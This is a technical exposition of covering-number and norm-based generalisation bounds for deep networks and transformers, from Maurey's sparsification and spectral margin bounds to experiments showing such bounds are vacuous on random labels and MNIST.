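A cover of all the weights in a network has an entropy proportional to their number, which makes the bound vacuous when the weights outnumber the examples. For linear predictors, limiting the norm of the weights avoids this problem. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky, extends this approach to deep networks. The proof covers the outputs of each layer on the sample and combines the covers with the composition rule. It then applies the ramp loss and Dudley's integral.

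### Maurey's sparsification

Let $U$ be a weighted average of $N$ vectors $V_1,\dots,V_N$, each of length at most $b$. Draw $k$ of these vectors at random, with repetition, so that the probability of drawing $V_i$ equals its weight in $U$. Each draw has mean $U$, and so does the average $\bar U$ of the $k$ draws. Since the draws are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar U-U\|^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|V\|^2-\|U\|^2}{k}\le\frac{b^2}{k},$$

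where $V$ is a single draw. At least one outcome is no worse than the mean, so some average of $k$ vertices lies within $b/\sqrt k$ of $U$. There are at most $N^k$ ways to choose $k$ vertices in order. Taking $k=b^2/\varepsilon^2$, rounded up, therefore gives a cover of all weighted averages at scale $\varepsilon$, with entropy at most $k\ln N$.

For example, the vectors in $\mathbb{R}^p$ whose absolute entries add up to at most 1 are the weighted averages of $2p$ vertices, the coordinate vectors and their negatives. At scale 0.1, $k=100$ and the entropy is at most $100\ln(2p)$, which is 760 for $p=1{,}000$ and 1,451 for $p=1{,}000{,}000$. The volume argument, applied to the unit ball containing these vectors, gives bounds of about 3,040 and 3.04 million.

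Gilles Pisier published the lemma in 1980 and credited it to Bernard Maurey.

### The matrix covering lemma

A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix. Let the rows of $X$ be the $n$ inputs, each with $d$ coordinates, and let column $j$ of $A$ hold the incoming weights of unit $j$, for $m$ units. The layer then computes $XA$. Let $B$ be the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and let $\|A\|_{2,1}$ be the sum of the lengths of the columns of $A$. The distance between two output matrices is the root-mean-square distance between their rows, which extends the L2 distance on the sample to vector outputs. The matrix covering lemma states that the outputs $XA$ of all matrices with $\|A\|_{2,1}\le a$ satisfy

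$$\ln N_2(\varepsilon)\le\Big\lceil\frac{a^2B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

The proof uses $2dm$ vertices, each an $n\times m$ matrix with one nonzero column. That column is plus or minus a column of $X$, which holds the values of one input coordinate across the sample, rescaled to have root-mean-square 1. Let $c_i$ be the root-mean-square of coordinate $i$ before rescaling, so that $\sum_ic_i^2=B^2$. The product $XA$ combines the vertices with coefficients $c_i|A_{ij}|$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the coefficients for unit $j$ sum to at most $B$ times the length of column $j$ of $A$, so all the coefficients sum to at most $aB$. Maurey's lemma with $b=aB$ completes the proof.

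With this choice of norm, the size of the matrix appears only inside the logarithm. If the limit $a$ applies instead to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, the paper's general lemma gives an entropy $m$ times as large.

### Induction over the layers

A network with $L$ layers computes

$$F(x)=\sigma_L\big(A_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(A_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(A_1x)\cdots)\big).$$

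Each $\sigma_i$ is a fixed $\rho_i$-Lipschitz function with $\sigma_i(0)=0$, such as a ReLU on every coordinate. Let $W$ be the largest number of inputs or units in any layer. Two limits define the class:

- The spectral norm $\|A_i\|_\sigma$, which is the largest factor by which $A_i$ stretches a vector, is at most $s_i$.
- The norm $\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ is at most $b_i$. It adds up, over the units of the layer, the distance between each unit's incoming weights and its reference weights.

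The reference matrix $M_i$ can be any matrix fixed before anyone sees the data. It may be zero, the weights at initialisation, or the identity matrix for networks whose layers stay close to the identity map.

Let $h_i$ denote the outputs of layer $i$ on the sample and $\hat h_i$ their stand-ins, with $\hat h_0=h_0$ equal to the inputs. Given $\hat h_{i-1}$, cover all the products $A_i\hat h_{i-1}$ at scale $\varepsilon_i$, and let $\hat h_i$ be $\sigma_i$ applied to the nearest member of this cover. Then

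$$\|h_i-\hat h_i\|\le\rho_is_i\|h_{i-1}-\hat h_{i-1}\|+\rho_i\varepsilon_i.$$

The first term is the error inherited from the layer below, and the second is the new error. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

$$\|h_L-\hat h_L\|\le\sum_{i=1}^L\varepsilon_i\,\rho_i\prod_{j>i}\rho_js_j.$$

The spectral norms of all later layers multiply the error made at layer $i$. With ten ReLU layers of spectral norm 2, an error of 0.001 at the first layer can grow to 0.512 at the output.

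Each $\hat h_{i-1}$ needs its own cover of layer $i$, so the sizes of the covers multiply and the entropies add up. The inputs to layer $i$ have root-mean-square length at most $B\prod_{j<i}\rho_js_j$, and by the matrix covering lemma the layer's entropy is at most

$$\frac{b_i^2B^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon_i^2}\prod_{j<i}\rho_j^2s_j^2.$$

The reference matrix only shifts the cover by the fixed amount $M_i\hat h_{i-1}$, which leaves its size unchanged.

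The bound on the inputs to layer $i$ assumes that $\hat h_{i-1}$ comes from weights within the class, but Maurey's averages may not. Replacing each average with a class output that it covers fixes this but doubles the scale, as with the internal covers described earlier. The published proof omits this step, which multiplies the entropy by at most 4 and the final bound by at most 2.

### Dividing the error among the layers

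Suppose the total error may be $\varepsilon$, and layer $i$ gets a share $\alpha_i$ of it, with the shares adding up to 1. Its scale is then $\varepsilon_i=\alpha_i\varepsilon/(\rho_i\prod_{j>i}\rho_js_j)$, and its entropy becomes

$$\frac{B^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\rho_j^2s_j^2\Big)\frac{(b_i/s_i)^2}{\alpha_i^2}.$$

The full product of norms appears at every layer. Earlier layers' norms enter because they enlarge the layer's inputs, and later layers' norms enter because they magnify its errors.

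Shares proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$ minimise the sum over layers. If two layers have ratios $b_i/s_i$ of 1 and 8, for instance, the best shares are 1/5 and 4/5, and the last factors add up to 125. Equal shares would give 260. The entropy of the whole network is then

$$\ln N_2(\varepsilon)\le\frac{B^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\rho_j^2s_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

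The bound does not contain the number of weights, but it can still grow with the width $W$ through the norm ratios. With $M_i=0$, the ratio of the two norms of a matrix lies between 1 and $W$. It is 1 for a matrix with only one non-zero weight and 1,000 for an orthogonal $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix.

### What ten layers of norm 2 contribute

The generalisation bound scales with the square root of the entropy. Ten ReLU layers of spectral norm 2 multiply the entropy by $2^{20}$, or about a million, and therefore multiply the bound by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Since the bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting this factor takes about a million times as many examples. With norms of 1.1, the factors are only 6.7 for the entropy and 2.6 for the bound, and with norms of 1 both factors are 1.

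As with any Lipschitz constant, the product matters only relative to the margins.

### The margin bound

Passing from the scores to the ramp loss multiplies the scale of the cover by $2/\gamma$. The entropy still grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, for which Dudley's integral gives a bound of order $\ln n/\sqrt n$. Define

$$R=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\rho_is_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

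With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class then satisfies

$$\text{population error}\le\hat R_\gamma+\frac{72\,RB\ln(2W)\ln n}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\frac8n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the sample with margin at most $\gamma$. The published statement has $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the last term, but its proof gives $\ln(2/\delta)$. The number of classes does not appear separately.

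So far, $\gamma$, $B$ and all the norm limits must be fixed before the data are drawn. To allow values measured after training, the proof takes a union bound over a grid of limits and gives each combination its own share of $\delta$. The grid for the norms has steps of $1/L$, so the bound contains each measured norm plus $1/L$. If the spectral norms are at least 1, adding $1/L$ to each multiplies their product by at most $e$. The constant 72 becomes 144, and the last term gains some logarithms. With measured norms in place of the limits, $R$ is the spectral complexity of the trained network.

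### The product cannot be removed in general

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also prove a lower bound. If the only restriction on a class of ReLU networks is that the product of spectral norms is at most $r$, its Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times $rB/\sqrt n$. (The theorem as printed omits a factor of $1/n$.)

The proof embeds a linear predictor in a deep network. For a weight vector $a$, the first layer computes $a\cdot x$ and $-a\cdot x$, and the ReLU keeps the positive value and sets the other to zero. The middle layers pass both values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first to recover $a\cdot x$. The product of spectral norms is $2\|a\|$, so the class contains every linear predictor with weights of length up to $r/2$. The complexity of these predictors alone is of order $rB/\sqrt n$.

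This lower bound does not contain the factor with the ratios $b_i/s_i$, so it leaves open whether that factor is necessary. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) strengthened it by a factor of $\sqrt W$ for networks of width $W$ with limits on the spectral norms alone. Limiting only how far each layer can stretch a vector therefore cannot give a width-independent bound.

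### AlexNet with true and random labels

If a network can fit any labels on the training set, its VC-dimension bound is the same for real and random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested whether their complexity measure distinguishes the two cases. They trained AlexNet with plain stochastic gradient descent, without regularisation, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then retrained it with random labels, which the network can memorise but cannot use to predict the labels of new examples.

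For each training example, they divided the margin by $RB/\sqrt n$, the main term of the bound without its logarithms and constants. Larger normalised margins mean a smaller bound. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins had similar distributions with true and random labels, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller with random labels. MNIST, the easier task, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10 with true labels, but slightly smaller ones with random labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the normalised margins were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the test error was high.

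Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, barely changed the distribution of normalised margins, which fits its small effect on test error. Predictions with small margins were also less robust to noise. Adding noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins changed the predicted class in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins.

The bound thus tracked the difficulty of the tasks, and the paper used it to compare distributions rather than to put a useful numerical limit on the error rate. The evidence comes from one network design and a few datasets. It also does little to support any particular choice of norm, because replacing the (2,1) norm in $R$ with other norms made a negligible difference to the results.

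### Reducing the dependence on depth

Even if every spectral norm is 1, the bound grows with depth. Each ratio $\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}/\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is at least 1, so with $M_i=0$ the sum over layers contributes a factor of at least $L^{3/2}$. Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound becomes trivial once the depth is of order $n^{1/3}$.

Their main result uses no covers. Earlier proofs bounded the Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time, and each removal cost a factor of 2, or $2^L$ in total. Golowich and colleagues remove the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, as in the proof of Massart's lemma. The factors of 2 then contribute only $\ln 2^L=L\ln2$, and the best choice of the exponential's parameter reduces this to a square root. If $M_i$ now denotes an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $i$, and $B$ an upper limit on the length of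 every input, the complexity is at most

$$\frac{B\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\prod_iM_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

For ten layers the depth factor falls from 1,024 to 4.7. In exchange, the proof assumes that the activation function is ReLU-like, and the product contains Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms. The difference can be enormous. If each of ten layers has 100 singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of Frobenius norms is $10^{10}$. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions.)

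The same paper also proves a bound that does not depend on depth, but its rate in $n$ is slower. If the product of Frobenius norms stays bounded as a network gets deeper, and the product of spectral norms does not vanish, some layer must be close to a matrix of rank one. Such a layer passes on essentially a single number, so everything after it acts as a Lipschitz function of one variable. The resulting bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of bounded products quite restrictive in practice, because the product is $2^L$ even if each layer's Frobenius norm is only 2.

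*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that needs a limit on the Frobenius norm of the first layer only and uses spectral norms for the other layers. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, but the number of examples it requires can be exponential. For linear predictors with several outputs and Frobenius norm at most $B$, the paper shows that guaranteeing accuracy $\varepsilon$ for predictors of every size takes about $2^{B^2/\varepsilon^2}$ examples, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. With $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is of order 100.

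### Margins at every layer

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid the product of norms by redefining the margin. Write the network as a composition of layers $f_1,\dots,f_L$, and disturb all of them at once:

$$h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\|h_{i-1}\|,\qquad h_0=x.$$

The all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ over layer perturbations $\delta_i$ that make the network misclassify the example. It is zero if the network is already wrong.

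Suppose $\hat f_i$ differs from $f_i$ by at most $\varepsilon_i\|h\|$ on every input $h$. Under this definition, replacing $f_i$ with $\hat f_i$ has the same effect as a disturbance $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon_i$. Replacing every layer changes the all-layer margin by at most $\sqrt{\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}$, without multiplying the errors by the norms of later layers. The entropy of the class of margins at this scale is at most the sum of the layers' entropies at scales $\varepsilon_i$.

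If layer $i$ has entropy at most $C_i^2/\varepsilon^2$, then with high probability every network without training errors has a population error of at most the order of

$$\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\frac1{m(x_k,y_k)^2}\Big)^{1/2}\ln^2n,$$

plus a smaller term. A sum over layers has replaced the product. This does not contradict the lower bound above, which applies to classes restricted only by their norms. The new requirement is that the trained network be stable at every layer on the training examples. If later layers strongly magnify small disturbances there, the all-layer margins are tiny and the bound is large. For smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma bound $1/m$ using the output margin, the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs and the slopes between layers, all measured at the individual example. They also designed a training method that enlarges the all-layer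 margin, and it improved test accuracy on the CIFAR datasets.

### Low-rank weights

The ratio $b_i/s_i$ and the number of weights both overstate the complexity of a matrix with only a few large singular values. Ledent and colleagues split each matrix at a threshold $\tau$, as described above for transformers, and measure it by

$$S_p=\sum_j\sigma_j^p,\qquad 0\le p\le2,$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are its singular values. $S_0$ is the rank and $S_2$ is the squared Frobenius norm. At most $S_p/\tau^p$ singular values exceed $\tau$, which limits the rank of the first part. The second part has at most $W$ singular values, all of them at most $\tau$, so its Frobenius norm is at most $\tau\sqrt W$. A cover that counts parameters suits the first part, and a norm-based cover suits the second.

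The resulting bound raises the product of spectral norms to the power $p/(p+2)$ instead of 1. For ten layers of norm 2, this gives a factor of 32 when $p=2$, about 10 when $p=1$ and 1 when $p=0$. The bound holds for all values of $p$ at once, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training. With $p=0$ and matrices of rank $r$, the bound requires on the order of $WrL^2$ examples, up to logarithms, compared with $W^2L^2$ from counting all the weights. For width 1,000, depth 10 and rank 10, the two expressions equal 1 million and 100 million.

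The method helps only if the trained matrices are close to low rank. The width also reappears as an explicit factor, and even at $p=2$ the bound does not reduce to the purely norm-based one.

Weight decay gives some reason to expect low rank. When a deep network without activation functions factors a matrix $A$ into $L$ layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is $L\sum_j\sigma_j(A)^{2/L}$. As $L$ grows, the sum over $j$ approaches the rank of $A$, so weight decay in a very deep linear network is nearly a penalty on rank. Ledent and colleagues cite similar results for networks with activation functions under specific conditions.

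### Deep variation spaces

Maurey's lemma works best when the class is a set of weighted averages. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, define deep networks in this form. Their first class contains linear functions plus constants, with bounded weights. To build each later class, they apply the activation to functions in the previous class, then take all linear combinations whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1, along with the limits of these combinations. The layers can be infinitely wide.

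For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, the L1 and L2 entropies of the depth-$L$ class are at most of order

$$\frac{L+\ln d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the width, and it grows linearly with depth instead of like $L^3$. Nakhleh and Nowak first bound the Rademacher complexity with the method of Golowich and colleagues and then convert the result into an entropy bound, which reverses the usual order. They also prove a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$, so the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ in their upper bound is nearly right in high dimensions. For $d=100$, the exponent in the lower bound is 1.94.

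The assumption is a limit on the path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. A network with path norm $V$ belongs to the class scaled up by $V$, whose entropy is $V^2$ times as large. Doubling the weights in ten layers multiplies $V$ by 1,024, so the entropy still depends exponentially on depth through $V$.

Depth adds little to the function class when the path norm is held fixed. For functions of one variable, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the ReLU class of any depth is contained in a fixed multiple of the two-layer class. Deep networks can represent rapidly oscillating functions with few units, but this depends on rescaling that accumulates from layer to layer, and the path norm includes all of that rescaling.

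### Covers for transformers

A transformer, the usual design for language models, takes a sequence of $T$ tokens and represents each as a vector. An attention head outputs weighted averages of linearly transformed tokens. It computes the weights by scoring each token and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The same weight matrices act on every token, so their size need not depend on $T$. However, a covering argument that simply adds up the approximation errors over all the tokens introduces a factor of $T$.

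Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) avoid this factor in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. If no score changes by more than $\eta$, the softmax weights change by at most $2\eta$ in total, however many tokens there are. So it is enough to cover the scores and the transformed tokens in the maximum norm over all $nT$ tokens in the sample. Thresholds needed large covers in the maximum norm, but for linear maps with bounded norms it adds only a factor of order $\ln(nT)$ to the entropy. With 100,000 sequences, going from 1,000 tokens each to a million raises this logarithm from 18.4 to 25.3. The new assumption limits the (2,1) norms of the weight matrices, along with their spectral norms.

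Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove the remaining logarithm by covering the matrices themselves. Suppose the absolute entries of a $k\times d$ matrix add up to at most $a$. Treating the matrix as one long vector, Maurey's lemma gives a cover in Frobenius norm. The error on an input of length at most $B$ is at most $B$ times the error in the matrix, so the entropy is at most

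$$\frac{a^2B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2dk+1)$$

for any number of tokens. The price is a stricter limit on the weights. The sum of absolute entries, or (1,1) norm, can be $\sqrt k$ times the (2,1) norm. If $k=1{,}000$ and the entries have similar sizes, the entropy grows by a factor of 1,000, far more than the logarithm saved. The exchange makes sense mainly for sparse matrices.

Both results still have a factor $C^L$ for error growth through the layers, where $C$ depends on the spectral norms and Lipschitz constants. Sakai and Imaizumi reduce this factor with the same low-rank split that Ledent and colleagues use. The table gives the leading factor of each bound for $L$ layers of $N\times N$ matrices, omitting constants, most logarithms and the common $1/\sqrt n$. In the table, $r$ is the rank, and $\|W\|_{2,1}$, $\|W\|_{1,1}$ and $\|W\|_F$ are norms of the weight matrices.

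| Bound | Leading factor | Dependence on sequence length |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | $\lVert W\rVert_{2,1}\,C^L L^{3/2}$ | logarithmic |
| Trauger and Tewari | $\lVert W\rVert_{1,1}\,C^L L^{3/2}$ | none |
| Sakai and Imaizumi, $p=0$ | $r^{1/2}\,L\,N^{1/2}$ | logarithmic |
| Sakai and Imaizumi, $p=2$ | $\lVert W\rVert_F^{1/2}\,C^{L/2}L^{3/2}N^{3/4}$ | logarithmic |

The low-rank bounds replace some or all of the exponential factor with an explicit power of $N$. Sakai and Imaizumi calculated versions of these factors for a family of small BERT language models. The factors from their own bounds grew more slowly with depth and with $N$ than the factor from Edelman and colleagues.

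Other work improves the rate in $n$. *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (Truong, 2024) uses limits on rank to get a bound for single-layer transformers that is independent of sequence length and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, without the usual $\ln n$ factor. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) keeps the (1,1) limits and reaches a rate of $1/n$. That rate applies to the excess risk, the amount by which the learned predictor's population risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class, not to the generalisation gap.

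None of these bounds improves as sequences get longer. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) instead treats length as a source of information, so its bounds depend on both the number and the length of the training strings. It assumes that the transformer computes with fixed numerical precision. For a given total number of tokens, using longer strings can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than using more strings.

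## How large the bounds are for real neural networks

A covering bound is informative only if the entropy of the class is much smaller than the number of examples. Experiments with random labels show that many image classifiers do not meet this condition.

### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

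| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

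The networks fitted nearly all of the random training labels, although their test accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing. Training took longer than with true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

The usual regularisers did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, the small Inception network still fitted every random label, but AlexNet did not. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 91.2% of the random labels even with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The networks also generalised without these regularisers. With true labels, weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

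The same paper proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. The proof projects the inputs onto a line where they all land at different points. It gives each point its own hidden unit, which is zero at all earlier points and positive from that point on. The output weights can then be set from left to right to fit each label in turn, because each weight affects the output at its own point but not at earlier ones. For 50,000 photographs with 2,352 pixel values each, 102,352 weights are enough.

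These results rule out an explanation of generalisation based only on the network design and the number of examples. With random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of 0 and a population error of 0.9. If a bound on the gap between these errors depends only on the design and sample size and holds for every distribution, it must therefore be at least 0.9 here, even though the gap with true labels is 0.14.

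A learner that can memorise random data can still generalise on real data. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that decision trees, like neural networks, do both. A tree that fits random labels is larger than one that fits real labels, but a neural network has the same number of weights in both cases.

### The entropy of a class that memorises

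Suppose a class can fit any labels on a sample of $n$ photographs. Then for any subset of the photographs, some function in the class labels that subset correctly and the rest incorrectly, so the class's 0–1 losses on the sample include all $2^n$ patterns of zeros and ones.

An L1 cover can do little to reduce this number. Two patterns are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if they differ in at most $\varepsilon n$ places. For $\varepsilon\le1/2$, the number of patterns this close to a given one is at most $2^{nH(\varepsilon)}$, where

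$$H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

is the binary entropy. The same limit holds if the centre is a vector with entries between 0 and 1. Every cover therefore needs at least $2^n/2^{nH(\varepsilon)}$ members, and

$$\ln N_1(\varepsilon)\ge n\,(1-H(\varepsilon))\ln2.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the right-hand side is $0.37n$, or about 18,400 for 50,000 photographs. With the losses shifted by 1/2, the one-cover bound on the gap is then at least

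$$2\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\ln2\,(1-H(\varepsilon))},$$

even without the term for confidence. This equals 1.18 at scale 0, 1.06 at 0.1 and 1.01 at 0.25. It never falls below 1, because $1-H(\varepsilon)\ge(1-2\varepsilon)^2/(2\ln2)$. The sample size $n$ has cancelled, so more data does not help as long as the class can still memorise all of it.

Chaining does not help either, because the Rademacher complexity of these losses is exactly 1/2 and symmetrisation doubles it, giving a bound of at least 1. The experiments tested only a few of the possible labellings, but the complexity is an average over random signs, so fitting typical random labels is enough to make it large.

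A different proof technique could not make the bound for the whole class small. Take a sample of 25,000 photographs and a ghost sample of another 25,000, all with their true labels. A class that can fit any labels on all 50,000 contains a network that classifies every photograph in the sample correctly and every photograph in the ghost sample incorrectly. Its average losses on the two samples differ by 1, so its absolute gaps on them add up to at least 1. The expected largest absolute gap for 25,000 examples is therefore at least 1/2.

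A bound is useful only if the class of networks it covers excludes most of those that memorise their training labels. Limiting the weight norms might exclude them, since AlexNet's spectral complexity relative to its margins was larger after training on random labels than after training on true ones.

### Classical bounds for networks trained on MNIST

Li and Xu measured several complexities for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, trained on the 60,000 digits of MNIST. The first two hidden layers had 2,048 units each. The other seven all had the same width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096 across the networks. The training error was at most 0.02%, and the gap between test and training error ranged from 0.016 to 0.022.

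The number of weights $P$ and the VC-dimension estimate $PL\ln P$, given without its unknown constant, measure each network's complexity. A bound on the error rate contains $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$, and the table gives this value for both measures. The last column gives the finite-class bound for 32-bit weights, $\sqrt{32P\ln2/(2n)}$, which has no unknown constants.

| Width of the last seven hidden layers | Measured gap | $\sqrt{P/n}$ | $\sqrt{PL\ln P/n}$ | Counting 32-bit weights |
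|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 0.0205 | 10 | 125 | 33 |
| 1,024 | 0.0215 | 15 | 197 | 51 |
| 4,096 | 0.0210 | 44 | 596 | 146 |

All of these bounds are vacuous. For the smallest network, bringing $\sqrt{P/n}$ down to 0.1 would take about 600 million digits.

The spectral-norm bound lies between $2\times10^{15}$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$. Li and Xu label these values a margin bound but compare them directly with the VC dimension, as if they were a complexity. If they are a complexity, dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives between 190,000 and 490,000, still at least 800 times the VC value for the same network. An average factor of 32 for each of the ten layers is enough to produce $10^{15}$.

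The counting bound also grows with network size even when the measured gap does not. Widening the layers from 64 to 4,096 units hardly changed the gap but more than quadrupled the bound. Li and Xu also trained residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs, on CIFAR-10. Going from 20 to 110 layers reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.058, while $\sqrt{P/n}$ rose from 2.3 to 5.9. Norm-based bounds can have the same problem. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some of them are negatively correlated with generalisation.

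### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound that is far too large could still shrink at the right rate as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this with networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after every example, and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule made networks trained on different amounts of data comparable.

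The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error to 37% of its previous value but made the bounds about five times as large.

The bounds grow with $n$ because the norms do. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew like $n^{0.4}$. The bounds divide each layer's distance by its spectral norm, which removes a factor of about $n^{0.2}$ if the layers share the growth in the product equally. With the usual factor of $1/\sqrt n$, the exponents add up to $1+0.4-0.2-0.5=0.7$, close to the measured 0.68.

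A linear predictor illustrates why norms can grow with the number of training examples $n$. Suppose the training inputs $x_i$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and each must have a margin of $\gamma = 10$. The shortest weight vector that achieves this is $10\sum_iy_ix_i$, whose length is $10\sqrt n$. The norm-based bound for linear predictors is of order $\|w\|/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which is 1 here for every $n$. Gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the weights, so these example-specific components can accumulate even when a simple shared feature separates the classes.

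There is no such formula for deep networks, but Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noise in the updates contributes. When they trained twice on the same data in a different order, the distance between the two sets of weights grew as fast as the distance from initialisation. With 16,384 examples, the bounds were about 100 times as large for the smallest batches as for the largest, although test error was slightly lower with small batches.

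The table gives the power of $n$ by which each quantity changed. A positive exponent means growth.

| Setting | Norm-based bounds | Test error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Width 1,024, one example per update | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| Same networks, using the median margin | 0.48 | −0.43 |
| Batches of 32 examples | −0.23 | −0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.07 | −0.35 |

The bounds thus scaled better for larger batches and shallower networks, but they still shrank more slowly than the test error. Using the median margin slows the growth, but half of the training set then counts as errors. The exponent was 0.94 at width 128 and 0.79 at width 2,000.

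The norms also grew with the training set size $n$ when networks were trained with squared error, and the distance from initialisation grew like $n^{0.35}$. Squared error can reach its minimum at finite weights. This suggests that the growth is not due only to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the weights of a network that fits its data grow without limit.

### Separating the causes

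Counting bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ but grow with the number of weights. Leroux and colleagues use covers of the weight space to give a bound whose main term is $\sqrt{2p\ln(nK^2)/n}$ for $p$ weights and a loss that is $K$-Lipschitz in them. With 60,000 examples and $K=1$, this term exceeds 1 at about 2,700 weights. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, count only the non-zero weights. Even without its constants and logarithms, their bound for ten layers and 60,000 examples is below 1 only if there are fewer than about 6,000 non-zero weights, which is 0.1% of the weights in Li and Xu's smallest network.

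Norm-based bounds for deep networks are large mainly because they include the product of the layers' norms. Even if each layer's norm is only 1.1, the product over 100 layers is about 14,000.

Bounds for networks with a single hidden layer contain no long product. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) report bounds below 1 for such networks even when the weights far outnumber the examples. For each hidden unit, they multiply the absolute output weight by the distance that training moved the unit's incoming weights, then add up the results. Suppose 10,000 units have output weights of 0.01 and incoming weight vectors of length 1, and training moved each incoming vector by 0.01. The sum is 1 when distances are measured from initialisation, compared with 100 when they are measured from zero.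 The bound also has a term for the hidden layer's outputs before training.

Constants in the proof can make a bound vacuous on their own. With its factor of 72 and its logarithms, the main term of the spectral margin bound is about 25 for width 1,024, 60,000 examples and $RB/\gamma=1$. Bringing it below 1 would take around 100 million examples. A factor of 25 is small compared with $10^{15}$, so the spectral bound for Li and Xu's networks would have been vacuous even with better constants.

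Bounds with the same order of growth can also differ greatly in size. Ledent and colleagues compare two counting bounds for convolutional networks that are the same up to constants and logarithmic factors, which are much smaller in one of them. *Bound to Disagree* points out that some other bounds contain unspecified universal constants, so nobody can calculate their values.

Even perfect constants would not fix the problem that norms grow with the amount of data. The linear example above has no product over layers and its constant is 1, but its bound stays at 1 however much data there is.

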